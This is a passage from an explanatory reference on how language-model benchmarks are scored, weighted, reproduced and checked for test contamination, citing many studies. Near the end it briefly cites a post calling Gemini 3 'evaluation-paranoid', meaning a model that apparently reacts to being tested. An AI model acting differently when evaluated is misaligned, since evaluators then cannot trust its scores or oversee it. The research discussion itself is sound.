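Scores can share a strong common factor even when the ranking of models depends on how the scores are weighted. In Sha and Zhao's data, six scores behaved like fewer than two independent ones, yet random weights often changed which model ranked first. This is probably because the common factor mostly separates strong models from weak ones. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the factor's variation. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so almost any weights will rank a current model above one from several years ago. The common factor is less help in choosing between close rivals, which is the choice a buyer is more likely to face.

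Correlations can even change sign in a narrower group of models. Across all 4,576 models, scores on MATH and on MuSR, a reasoning test, had a correlation of about +0.5. In a subset of 188 mostly well-known models it was −0.64. Sha and Zhao show what this does to an average. If two standardised scores have correlation ρ, then no average with positive weights can have a correlation with both of them above

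√((1 + ρ) / 2)

For ρ = −0.64 that ceiling is 0.42, so a combined score predicts at least one of the two abilities poorly within this subset. The subset was not a random sample, and the negative correlation may not hold for other groups of models.

A more practical reply is that a test needs only to predict how well a model will do its intended work. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that this predictive validity may prove to be a central criterion. Zhu tried a version of it by hiding the scores from each of twelve tests in turn and predicting them from the other eleven. For the four tests meant to resemble paid work, three factors predicted scores better than a single general index did. The mean squared error was 0.037 lower (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each test's scores have a variance of 1. The improvement is modest, and it reversed when Zhu used decision-tree methods,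 which fitted less well. A single index evidently captures most of the information in the other tests about these four. But Zhu predicted only benchmark scores and did not study performance in actual jobs.

Some disagreement between tests may also come from how well developers have prepared their models for each one. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compares model rankings on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA. The rankings differed when the models took the tests directly, but agreed much better after the researchers adapted each model to the task with reinforcement learning. This supports the idea of a shared underlying ability. It is less reassuring for people who use a model without adapting it, because they get the unprepared performance.

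### Does each test measure what its name suggests?

Choosing weights for "reasoning" and "safety" makes sense only if the tests with those names measure reasoning and safety. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. The concept comes from psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They check whether a test's items cover all the important parts of the ability, whether its tasks resemble real ones, whether its scores predict later performance, and whether those scores agree more with other tests of the same ability than with tests of different ones.

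Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how far the makers of language model benchmarks supply such evidence. They started with 46,114 papers, mostly published between 2020 and 2024, from six leading conferences. A keyword search of titles and abstracts narrowed these to 2,189, and screening by a language model narrowed them to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

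About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions covered contested ideas such as harmlessness. Only 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Only 17.1% of the benchmarks randomly sampled any of their items from a defined population of possible tasks, and 7% sampled all of them this way. Another 12.3% relied entirely on data that happened to be available. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with AIME, an American school mathematics competition. AIME bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a model's score is a poor guide to how well it handles larger numbers.

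The review judges GSM8K to be generally valid as a test of school mathematics, and raises more doubt only about its use as a test of logical reasoning in general. The review is limited because it leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and because most papers had one main reviewer. When reviewers coded 46 papers twice, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

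In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and examined how the scores correlated. If the benchmarks' labels were accurate, two tests of reasoning should rank models more similarly than a test of reasoning and a test of knowledge. For capabilities like these, scores often correlated just as strongly between benchmarks with different labels as between those with the same label. This fits the common factor, and suggests that separate scores for knowledge and reasoning may provide largely the same information.

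Safety tests had the opposite problem, because tests with the same label often ranked the models quite differently. A user therefore can't safely substitute one for another, although the disagreement doesn't prove that any of them is invalid. Two tests may define bias in different but defensible ways. The clearest case is BBQ, a test of social bias. Models' accuracy on it tracked their scores on reasoning tests more closely than their scores on other bias tests, so a good result may mainly show that a model reasons well. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ is often the only bias test reported in recent commercial releases.

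### Which tests do developers choose to highlight?

Developers have no agreed list of tasks, so they choose which scores to put in an announcement. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected all 231 benchmarks that eleven major developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. Of these, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in a single release.

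The most common test, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the analysed announcements, the tenth most common in 24.5%, and the fifteenth in 16%. In the formula, each developer gives most of the 231 tests a weight of zero, and the tests with a positive weight differ between companies. A reader who wants to compare two models from their announcements can use only the few tests that appear in both.

Popular tests of "general" knowledge and reasoning also lean heavily towards science. GPQA Diamond is 47% chemistry, 43% physics and 10% biology. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, is 41% mathematics and only 9% humanities and social sciences. Announcements also label the same test differently. The LiveCodeBench paper describes it as a programming test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Some called it a test of reasoning, and xAI at one point listed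 it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Baack and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks work more as flexible narrative devices than as standard measurements. The lack of overlap is good evidence that announcements are hard to compare, but weaker evidence about developers' motives. Some models in the sample produce images, audio or video, and these need different tests from a text model. The researchers also left out model cards, the more technical documents in which developers often report further results, including on safety. An independent leaderboard avoids the lack of overlap by giving every model the same tests, but its operator then decides which tasks to include and how much each counts.

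### What can reweighting recover?

If developers release a score for each task, outsiders can combine the scores themselves instead of accepting someone else's average. The law firm can apply its own weights to A and B, set a minimum score for contracts, or work out how much the weights would have to change to alter the ranking. A model that is ahead on every task ranks first under any weights. Item-level data with topic labels let outsiders do the same within a single test, so a hospital could count only the medical questions. Bommasani and colleagues recommended in 2021 that leaderboards let people adjust the ranking to their own values, and *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* cites a recent prototype in which users reweight groups of prompts and the ranking updates. But a reweighted score is noisy if it rests mostly on a small group of items.

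Tasks that nobody tested are beyond the reach of any weights. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, gives a simple formula for the effect of leaving them out. If W is the share of cases that the test excludes, the true gap between two models is

gap overall = (1 − W) × gap on tested cases + W × gap on untested cases

Suppose that A leads B by 7 points with the law firm's weights, but that the test doesn't cover 30% of the firm's work. B would have to be more than 16.3 points better on that work to be the better choice overall. The firm can judge whether this is plausible, but it can't tell from the released scores whether it is true.

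Li studied older and narrower benchmarks, for tasks such as recommending products, where a record of the full population sometimes survives. Seven of the ten benchmarks excluded between 20% and 99.97% of the units they could have covered. Li was able to measure the effect in one case, WN18RR, which tests whether a model can fill in missing links between word meanings in WordNet. Its candidate answers come from 41,105 of the 112,199 groups of synonyms it could have used. When Li added the rest, one of 15 pairs of models switched order, but not under another common metric. The exclusions therefore had a limited effect on this ranking, but Li could establish this only by scoring the models on the missing cases.

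The law firm can estimate W by listing its own work. There is no complete list of possible uses for a general-purpose model, so nobody can say what share of them a test suite leaves out. An outsider who finds a task missing has to write new items for it and run the model on them, which requires access to the model as well as the released data.

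## Why can one base model get different scores on the same test?

An outsider who has both the model and the test items still has to decide how to present the items. A base model only continues text, so the tester has to write a prompt whose likely continuation is an answer, then choose a rule for reading that answer from the model's output. Testers make these choices differently, which can change the same model's score by a few points or by tens of points.

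### Turning a text predictor into a test-taker

Testers call the solved questions at the start of a prompt "shots". The choice of examples affects the score, so *Models Know Models Best* (2026) averaged its results over five random draws of examples. The reported number of shots doesn't always match the prompt. According to Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard v1*, the harness puts six question-and-answer pairs before every item of the TruthfulQA test, even in the setting labelled zero-shot.

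The tester also decides whether the prompt includes the answer options. The lettered format, which the first section used for the atmosphere question, includes them. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the harness computes how probable each full answer is as the next piece of text. Cloze is closer to what a base model does in training. It also works without solved examples, which is why *Counting and Min-Cost Encoding for Tokenization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it. It can't handle an option such as "none of the above", because the prompt doesn't include the other options.

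Cloze scoring raises a problem of length. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the log-probability of an answer a after a question q is a sum over its m tokens:

ℓ(a) = log P(a₁ | q) + log P(a₂ | q, a₁) + … + log P(aₘ | q, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁)

No term in this sum can be positive, so every extra token tends to lower the total and short answers have an advantage. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, list four rules in common use:

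| Rule | Score of answer a |
|---|---|
| No normalisation | ℓ(a) |
| Per token | ℓ(a) / number of tokens |
| Per character | ℓ(a) / number of characters |
| Pointwise mutual information (PMI) | ℓ(a) − log P(a \| "Answer:") |

Suppose a one-token answer has a natural log-probability of −2.0 (about 13.5%) and a four-token answer has −3.2 (about 4.1%). Without normalisation, the short answer ranks first. Dividing by the number of tokens gives −2.0 and −0.8, so the long answer ranks first. If the long answer is correct, the model's score on the item changes from 0 to 1, although its probabilities haven't changed. Dividing by the number of characters instead can reverse the ranking again. If the short answer has 14 characters and the long one has 16, the results are −0.14 and −0.20, and the short answer ranks first.

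The PMI rule corrects for a different bias, which is that some phrases are improbable whatever the question. If the model gives the two answers log-probabilities of −2.5 and −9.0 after the word "Answer:" alone, their scores are 0.5 and 5.8. The long answer wins because the question raises its probability far more.

None of these rules is best on every test. Gu and colleagues tried all four on 15 base models. Dividing by characters gave every model its highest score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a text, while PMI gave every model its highest score on OpenBookQA, a science test. Dividing by characters also raised some models' scores on a test with yes-or-no answers, but only because "yes" has one more letter than "no".

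For mathematics and programming, testers usually let the model write freely, so they need one rule for where the answer stops and another for extracting it. Scores in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, suggest that such rules can badly distort results. On CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, the base version of Gemma 3 27B scored 12.4 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 73.9 when they had to write their answers. On a multiple-choice version, they scored 95.8 and 95.1. Gemma evidently could find the answers in the passage, so it most likely scored 12.4 because it wrote them in a form the scoring rule didn't accept.

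### Three MMLU scores for one LLaMA model

In 2023 users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that LLaMA, Meta's open model, had a much lower score on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. The investigation in Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs that all ran MMLU: the original code from the test's makers at Berkeley, Stanford's HELM, and the harness from the non-profit EleutherAI that the leaderboard used. These are some of the results, in per cent:

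| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

All three programs used nearly the same five-shot prompts. The EleutherAI harness left out a line naming the subject and added the word "Choices", and the original code had no "Question:" label. The scoring rules differed more. The original code compared only the probabilities of the four letters. HELM required the right letter to be the most probable continuation, so a model got no credit if it gave an unrelated word a higher probability. The EleutherAI harness compared the probabilities of whole answers, including both the letter and the text after it.

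LLaMA-65B led Falcon-40B by about 7 or 8 points under the first two programs and trailed it by 4 under the third. Weak models did better when the harness scored whole answers. GPT-NeoX-20B reached 33% this way, but was barely above the 25% expected from guessing when it had to pick letters. It apparently had some of the knowledge but couldn't express it as a letter.

The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the prompts from that of the scoring, and a software fault may also have contributed. In the forum thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a user blamed the way the harness split text into tokens, and reported that a later version raised the scores of LLaMA-based models by about 5 points on average. Hugging Face then began rerunning every model on updated code that matched the original scores. In another thread, *Is it possible to share commit hash or link of lm-evaluation-harness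 repository*, a user got 35.6% for LLaMA-7B, against 38.3% on the leaderboard, even with the version of the code that the leaderboard's staff had named. The gap can't be sampling error if both runs used the same questions.

Developers' own prompts were another source of confusion. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticizes developers for reporting MMLU scores from non-standard prompting techniques, because others could not compare those scores.

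### How much does punctuation matter?

A careful reader could find the differences between the three MMLU programs. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) studied smaller changes that most people would consider irrelevant. They varied the capitalization of labels such as "Passage" and "Answer", the punctuation and spacing around them, and the numbering of options, but kept the wording and solved examples the same. They tested open models on 53 classification tasks, with ten random formats for each.

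The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points. The largest gap for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points. Gaps persisted with larger models, more solved examples, and training to follow instructions. GPT-3.5, which the team could reach only through an online interface, had a median gap of 6.4 points.

Sclar and colleagues found only a weak correlation between models in which formats work well, so the choice of format can change which model scores higher. When one of LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least 2 points under a different format. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 items. The significance tests in the second section of this reference account for variation due to which questions are in the test, but not for variation due to format.

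These figures describe extremes, since two formats picked at random will usually differ by less than the best and worst of ten. The models are also now three years old. The remedy is the same whatever the exact size of the effect. Sclar and colleagues recommend publishing a range of scores over plausible formats, and they provide a search method that keeps the cost down. The method uses half its budget to look for the best format and half to look for the worst, concentrating on the candidates that look most extreme so far. Searching 320 formats on GPT-3.5 cost less than $10 per task on average.

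### OLMES, an attempt at a standard

Gu and colleagues instead fixed the set-up. They first collected published scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard listed Llama 2 13B at 59.4% and Llama 3 8B at 60.2%, which makes the two look about equal. Meta's documentation listed them at 67.6% and 78.6%. Both sources described the test as 25-shot, but the leaderboard used the cloze format and Meta had the models choose an answer letter.

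The OLMES standard covers ten multiple-choice tests. For each test, it sets the prompt text, five hand-picked examples with a balanced mix of correct letters, and a normalisation rule. The tester runs each test in both the lettered and cloze formats and keeps the higher score.

Evaluators run both formats because models learn to use letters fairly late. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest of the 15 models scored close to chance with letters but clearly above it with cloze. Llama 3 70B, the strongest, scored 93.7% with letters and only 69.0% with cloze. During the training of OLMo-7B-0424, a 7-billion-parameter model, lettered scores on MMLU stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, then overtook the cloze scores. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports a similar order for individual facts. The model under study could complete a sentence with a fact after 70,000 training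 steps and pick it from a list after 99,000, but needed 868,000 steps to answer negated multiple-choice questions.

Keeping the higher score is fair to weak models, but a ranking can then compare one model's cloze score with another's lettered score. Under OLMES, OLMo-7B scores 46.4% on ARC-Challenge in the cloze format, and its successor OLMo-7B-0424 scores 66.9% in the lettered format. A reader can't tell how much of the 20.5-point gap comes from knowing more science and how much from being better at answering with letters. Gu and colleagues mark which format produced each score, so readers can see when a comparison mixes formats.

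### Separating signal from noise in small models

Developers also need scores long before a model is finished. They train small models on candidate datasets, then train the large model on the dataset that gave the best scores. At that small size, most models score no better than guessing on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, and any differences between their scores may be noise.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, propose a way to tell which tests are useful at this stage. For a group of models of similar training cost, they define

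signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

For noise they use checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. A model changes very little between its last few checkpoints, so movement in its score there is mostly random:

noise = standard deviation over the last n checkpoints / mean score

Suppose ten models score between 40 and 50 on a test, with a mean of 45, and scores near the end of training have a standard deviation of 0.9. The signal is the range divided by the mean, or 0.22. The noise is the standard deviation divided by the mean, or 0.02, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about 11. If the models all scored between 44 and 46, the ratio would be about 2, and their order could easily change from one checkpoint to the next.

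To test the idea, Heineman and colleagues used models trained on 25 different datasets. For each test, they measured how often small models ranked a pair of datasets in the same order as billion-parameter models did. The correlation between this agreement and the signal-to-noise ratio was 0.79, so the ratio accounts for about 63% of the variation between tests. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted the agreement well.

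Ettinger and colleagues used this method to build OlmoBaseEval, the Olmo 3 team's test suite for base models. They measured noise on the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier model and signal on ten outside base models that used similar amounts of compute. They dropped BoolQ, a yes-or-no test, because models tended to switch between answering mostly yes and mostly no. They removed CruxEval, a test of predicting what code does, from its group average because its noise would have dominated the average. For several other tests, they replaced 1,000-item samples with the full set.

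The suite has 43 tasks. For small models it replaces right-or-wrong scoring with bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(correct answer | question) / length of the answer in bytes

Lower values are better. This measure improves as soon as the correct answer becomes more probable, even if a wrong answer is still more likely, so it can distinguish between models that would all score near chance on ordinary accuracy. The team tested models of many sizes and found that progress on this easy suite came before progress on the main one.

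The team kept four tests out of all development decisions and ran them only at release. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous generation, had called for every developer to keep such a held-out set and declare which tests are in it. Few outside checks take so little work for the developer to make possible, since it only has to publish a list, but readers must trust that nobody looked at the tests before release.

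A high signal-to-noise ratio shows that a test separates models reliably, but not whether they differ in knowledge or in skill with lettered options, since either would raise the ratio.

### Newer work on base-model set-ups

*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared whole evaluation set-ups rather than individual tests. The study used 80 tasks and 26 models with 2 billion parameters, each trained on a different body of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish text. The set-ups varied in eight choices, including the number of examples and prompts, the answer format, the normalisation and the way of averaging over tasks.

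The clearest example from Qian's team uses six Norwegian models. One set-up used the cloze format and measured accuracy, while the other used lettered options and measured the probability of the correct answer. The two also differed in normalisation and averaging. Kendall's τ between the rankings was −0.6, meaning that 12 of the 15 pairs of models changed order. The dataset that ranked first under one set-up ranked last under the other, so a developer choosing training data would have made opposite decisions depending on the set-up. The example is deliberately stark. Models this small are poor at lettered questions, and Qian's team would not recommend the second set-up for them.

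They judged each set-up by whether scores rose during training, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently from one checkpoint to the next. Using five examples and several prompts per task helped at every model size. Cloze questions and scoring by answer probability worked best for the small models, while answering by letter and scoring by accuracy became competitive in three larger ones. A set-up could meet all three criteria and still consistently measure the wrong thing.

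One of the choices they tested is easy to overlook. Guessing gives 25% on a four-option test and 50% on a two-option test, so a plain average mixes different scales. A common correction is

rescaled score = max(0, (score − chance) / (1 − chance))

With it, 40% on the first kind of test and 60% on the second both become 20%.

Teams working in other languages have used noise measurements to drop some of their tests. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which covers Portuguese models, found reasonably clear signals in only three tests, all based on Brazilian exams. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), which describes a small Hindi model, kept six of ten benchmarks. Both projects define the signal-to-noise ratio as the mean score divided by its standard deviation. A test whose scores never change also has a high ratio, so both projects check that scores rise with training.

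Careful selection of tests may not produce a much better suite. *InfiX-V1* (2026) surveyed 24 reports on base models and scored 44 candidate tests for popularity, stability, reliability and redundancy. Its suite had a split-half reliability of 0.883, a measure of how well two halves of a test agree. Randomly chosen suites of the same size averaged 0.866 and ranged from 0.842 to 0.891, so random selection could have done as well on this measure.

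### Practice on the format of a test

Some models have been trained more than others on the kind of question a test contains. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish this from having seen the test items themselves. A developer may add question-and-answer text to the pre-training data, or choose the data by how well small models trained on it do on benchmarks. Both practices can raise the score, though neither is cheating.

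They tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is the computing power used in pre-training, c is the level at which a model begins to do better than guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023, when developers' reports began to mention such practices, and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is the advantage of newer models at equal computing power, which was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on the mathematics test GSM8K.

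The team then gave every model the same extra training on similar tasks, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The advantage fell to half a point on each test and was no longer statistically significant. Most of the change came from the older models, some of which had scored at chance level before the extra training and made double-digit gains after it.

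The strongest evidence that format affects scores comes from changing the format alone. On ARC-Challenge with cloze scoring, newer models had no advantage over older ones. When the team rewrote the same questions with lettered options, newer models led by 12 points. On MMLU, switching to cloze scoring cut their lead from about 7 points to less than 1. If newer models led because they had memorised the answers or knew more, they should have kept their advantage in both formats.

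Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this with the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and athletes generally adopted it. The researchers likewise want every model to get the same preparation before the test.

As with the reinforcement learning experiment in the previous section, the resulting scores are weak evidence about the model that people use without extra training. The extra training also requires access to the weights or a tuning service, so outsiders can't apply it to every model. The finding covers models up to about 2024, and the practice has since become more open and more extensive. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the later stages of base training, and the result is still called a "base model".

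### What does a post-trained score reveal about the base model?

The scores of post-trained models are a poor guide to the base model underneath. Ettinger and colleagues report scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, for both versions of several models:

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 43.8 | 96.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.0 | 87.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 56.7 | 80.2 |

The order is exactly reversed, partly because the post-trained Olmo model (version 3.1) writes out long reasoning before it answers, and this version of Qwen was not built to do so. In the report's longer list, the base models with the lowest scores mostly stayed near the bottom after post-training. The base score therefore carries some information, but nobody could infer the 43.8 from the 96.2.

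How closely models' scores before and after fine-tuning correlate depends on the test. In experiments with small models, *The Magic Correlations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.99 on HellaSwag. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, the correlation was −0.31 for models with 240 million parameters and 0.32 for models with a billion.

*No Second Run* (2026), a November report from SII and Xinxu AI on an open model called 801, treats base scores as unreliable for this reason. During training, the team gave checkpoints a little fine-tuning and used the highest score across several testing protocols to estimate the model's ceiling. In the final comparison, the 801 base model beat base models from the Qwen3 and Nemotron 3.5 families and trailed a larger one from Qwen3.5. Its place happened to stay the same after all of them had the same fine-tuning.

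That comparison was possible because several developers still release base weights. The Allen Institute publishes its base models with their training data and intermediate checkpoints. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) compares small base models from the past year, including Apertus v1.1 and Olmo Hybrid, whose training data are public, and Google's Gemma 4 E2B, whose data are not. Alibaba's Qwen team released base versions of some Qwen 3 models but not of the 32-billion-parameter one, so Ettinger and colleagues could compare their model with it only after post-training. Neither their base-model tables nor the 801 comparison contains a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Outsiders can't measure how much of a model's score comes from pre-training if only the post-trained version is available.

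### The record that a rerun needs

Rerunning a test requires a record of at least the choices above and some smaller ones that Gu and colleagues had to make for OLMES.

| Part of the record | Details to include |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact checkpoint, tokeniser and numerical precision |
| Items | Version and split of the dataset, and which items the tester sampled |
| Prompt | Full text as sent, with the solved examples in order, every space and line break, and any start-of-text marker |
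| Length limit | The point at which the harness cuts long inputs |
| Scoring by probability | Letters or full answers, the normalisation rule, and whether a leading space counts towards length |
| Scoring by generated text | Temperature, stopping rule, maximum length and extraction code |
| Averaging | Weighting of subjects and tasks, and any correction for guessing |
| Software | Exact versions of the harness and its libraries |
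| Selection | Every set-up tried, if the reported score is the best of several |

Developers rarely report how many prompts they tried, and an outsider can't find out by rerunning the test. If a developer tries ten prompts, publishes the best score and fully documents the prompt that produced it, an outsider can reproduce that score without learning that the other nine were lower.

For tests scored by probability, the tester should also save the log-probability of every option. With these and the answer texts, an outsider can apply the length-based rules, or compute accuracy and answer probability, without running the model. To compute PMI, they also need each option's log-probability without the question. Switching from cloze to letter answers still requires a new run.

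Even with the full record, two runs may not match exactly. Gu and colleagues note that the type of processor and the number of items it handles at once can slightly alter the arithmetic, which changes the model's choice when two options are almost tied. An outsider can use the saved log-probabilities to check whether the options were almost tied on the items where the model's choice changed.

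## How can anyone tell whether a model has already seen the test?

An outsider with a full record of a test can repeat it exactly, but that doesn't show whether the questions were in the model's training data. This was rarely in doubt when researchers trained models on small, named datasets, because whoever designed an evaluation usually specified both the training set and a separate test set. With web-scale training, the developer chooses the training data and someone else chooses the test, as Zhang, Klyman and colleagues explain in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2025). The test is often public, but the developer often keeps the training data secret, so only the developer can compare the two.

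OpenAI reported GPT-4's results on programming problems from the competition site Codeforces and claimed there was no contamination. An outsider then found that the model solved all ten of the pre-2021 problems it was given and none of the more recent ones. Ten problems is a tiny sample, and the newer ones may have been harder, but a fall from 100% to 0% is difficult to explain without memorisation.

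### How do test items get into training data?

The simplest route is copying. Test-makers post their items on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, and developers' web crawlers collect those pages along with everything else. A model can also meet the material without meeting the test file, because many tests reuse older public text. SQuAD, a reading test, takes its passages from Wikipedia, and MMLU includes questions from professional exams. And anyone who tests a commercial model online has to send the items to the developer's servers, where the company may store them and later train on them. (A model with a search tool may also find answers during the test, but that is a separate problem from training.)

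Developers' filters don't always keep test questions out of training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of Olmo 3. They found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark on which the Olmo team reports results. The copies were in the data for reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for right answers. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

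### How much does exposure change a score?

The number of copies of a test in the training data strongly affects how much a model's score rises. For *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), researchers pre-trained dozens of models on data containing different numbers of copies of the MATH test set. Scores rose with the number of copies, most sharply at around 100, and larger models gained more. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023), Oren, Meister and colleagues cite earlier research in which a single copy barely affected performance.

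In *LeakScale*, Divyansh Singh (2026) measured the effect of exposure to test answers by controlling which answers each model saw. The experiment used 2,048 small database and Python tasks, each with a gap to fill and four possible values. Nothing in a task indicates which value is right, so a model that hasn't seen the answer can only guess. Singh trained two versions of each of two models, gave each version the answers to a different half of the tasks, and compared the versions task by task. Accuracy was about 25% without exposure and between 3.2 and 10.7 points higher with it. The gain was nearly the same when Singh reworded the tasks, and was still 2.8 to 5.6 points when the tasks had a different structure but the same underlying answer.

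The experiment is good evidence that exposure raises scores and that rewording a question doesn't remove the advantage. The effect sizes are harder to generalize to ordinary benchmarks, because a model can often work out the answer to a real question, which was impossible here, and because each training record appeared 32 times.

### Searching the training data

Anyone who has the training data can search it for test items. The usual method is n-gram matching, a search for runs of n consecutive words or tokens that occur in both a test item and a training document. OpenAI checked GPT-3 using 13-grams and GPT-4 using matching strings of 50 characters.

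The question "Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere?" has nine words, so it contains five 5-grams, starting with "Which gas makes up most". A web page with an exact copy of the question shares all five. Neither a paraphrase, such as "What is the main ingredient of the air around our planet?", nor a Tamil translation shares any. The question is too short to contain a 13-gram, so a search with n = 13 could find it only if the search included the answer options.

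Searching for short runs of matching text catches more copies but raises more false alarms. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues looked at overlaps between common tests and The Pile, a public training set. Some were leaked questions, but others were quotations from news stories, the alphabet written out as a list, or the stock opening of a question in a law school entrance exam. The stock opening suggests that the training data include exams of that kind, but it doesn't prove that a particular question leaked. Developers also differ in the run length they choose, whether they accept near-matches, and how many matches they require, so readers can't directly compare their overlap figures.

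A searcher can find reworded copies by using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on small models for devices such as robots, describes searching pre-training data for shared 5-grams, with more weight on rare ones, and searching fine-tuning data by embedding. Its developers counted a fine-tuning example as contaminated only if it matched a test item in both its meaning and the answer it asked for.

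Spiesberger and colleagues did this on a much larger scale. They took a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pre-training data and all of its later training data, about 260 gigabytes of text, and used embeddings to find the closest matches to each test item. A language model then judged whether each match was a "semantic duplicate", meaning that anyone who learned to solve it could also solve the test item. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of the Codeforces problems. When they ran developers' published filters on these duplicates, no filter removed more than 6.5% of them.

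This is strong evidence that ordinary filters miss reworded copies, but weaker evidence that the tests leaked. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate in the training data is another function that does this. Any large collection of Python code will contain such a function. The overlap hardly matters if MBPP is supposed to measure whether a model can write common functions, but it matters much more if a developer cites the score as evidence that the model can solve unfamiliar problems.

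### Questioning the model without its training data

Most outsiders have access only to the model and the test. One approach is to give the model the test's name and the beginning of an item, and see whether it can complete the item word for word. If it can, and the text is long and unusual, this is convincing evidence that the model has seen the item. Failure is only weak evidence that it hasn't, because a model may benefit from a text it can't recite, and a developer can train it not to recite.

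Another approach uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of an item. Unfamiliar text usually contains a few words to which the model gives a very low probability, such as a name or an unusual number. If the model has trained on the text, those probabilities should be higher. The tester therefore keeps only the least likely tokens, say the lowest 20%, and averages their log-probabilities. In a ten-token sentence, the two lowest values might be −9 and −7, averaging −8. After the model trains on the sentence, they might rise to −3 and −2, averaging −2.5.

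A predictable sentence gets a high average probability even from a model that has never seen it, but the method assumes that only memory produces a high average. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) cites recent evidence that such signals may become much less informative at the scale of pre-training. The tester also needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

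### Canary strings

Some test-makers put a canary string in their files, which is a long random code that should appear nowhere else. A developer can search the training data for the code and drop any document that contains it. If a finished model can reproduce the code, some document containing it was probably in the training data. BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, popularised the idea. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, other test-makers built their own codes around the BIG-bench one so that a filter for the original would catch their files too.

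The filtering has evidently failed at times. The post lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the models where the string showed up. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Gemini 3 can reliably produce it, and its author infers that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data.

A model can learn a benchmark's canary string without seeing any test items, because the string also appears in blog posts about evaluation. A commenter who claimed direct knowledge of Gemini said that Google filters out text containing benchmark questions, whether or not a canary is present. Such a filter would keep a blog post that quotes the string but none of the questions. The evidence that GPT-4 saw test items is stronger because it doesn't rest on the string alone. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) relays a finding that the base model perfectly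 recalled large portions of the code for four of 19 BIG-bench tasks.

A model that can't produce the string may still have seen the test. People can repost the questions without the string, and many tests never had one.

### The ordering test

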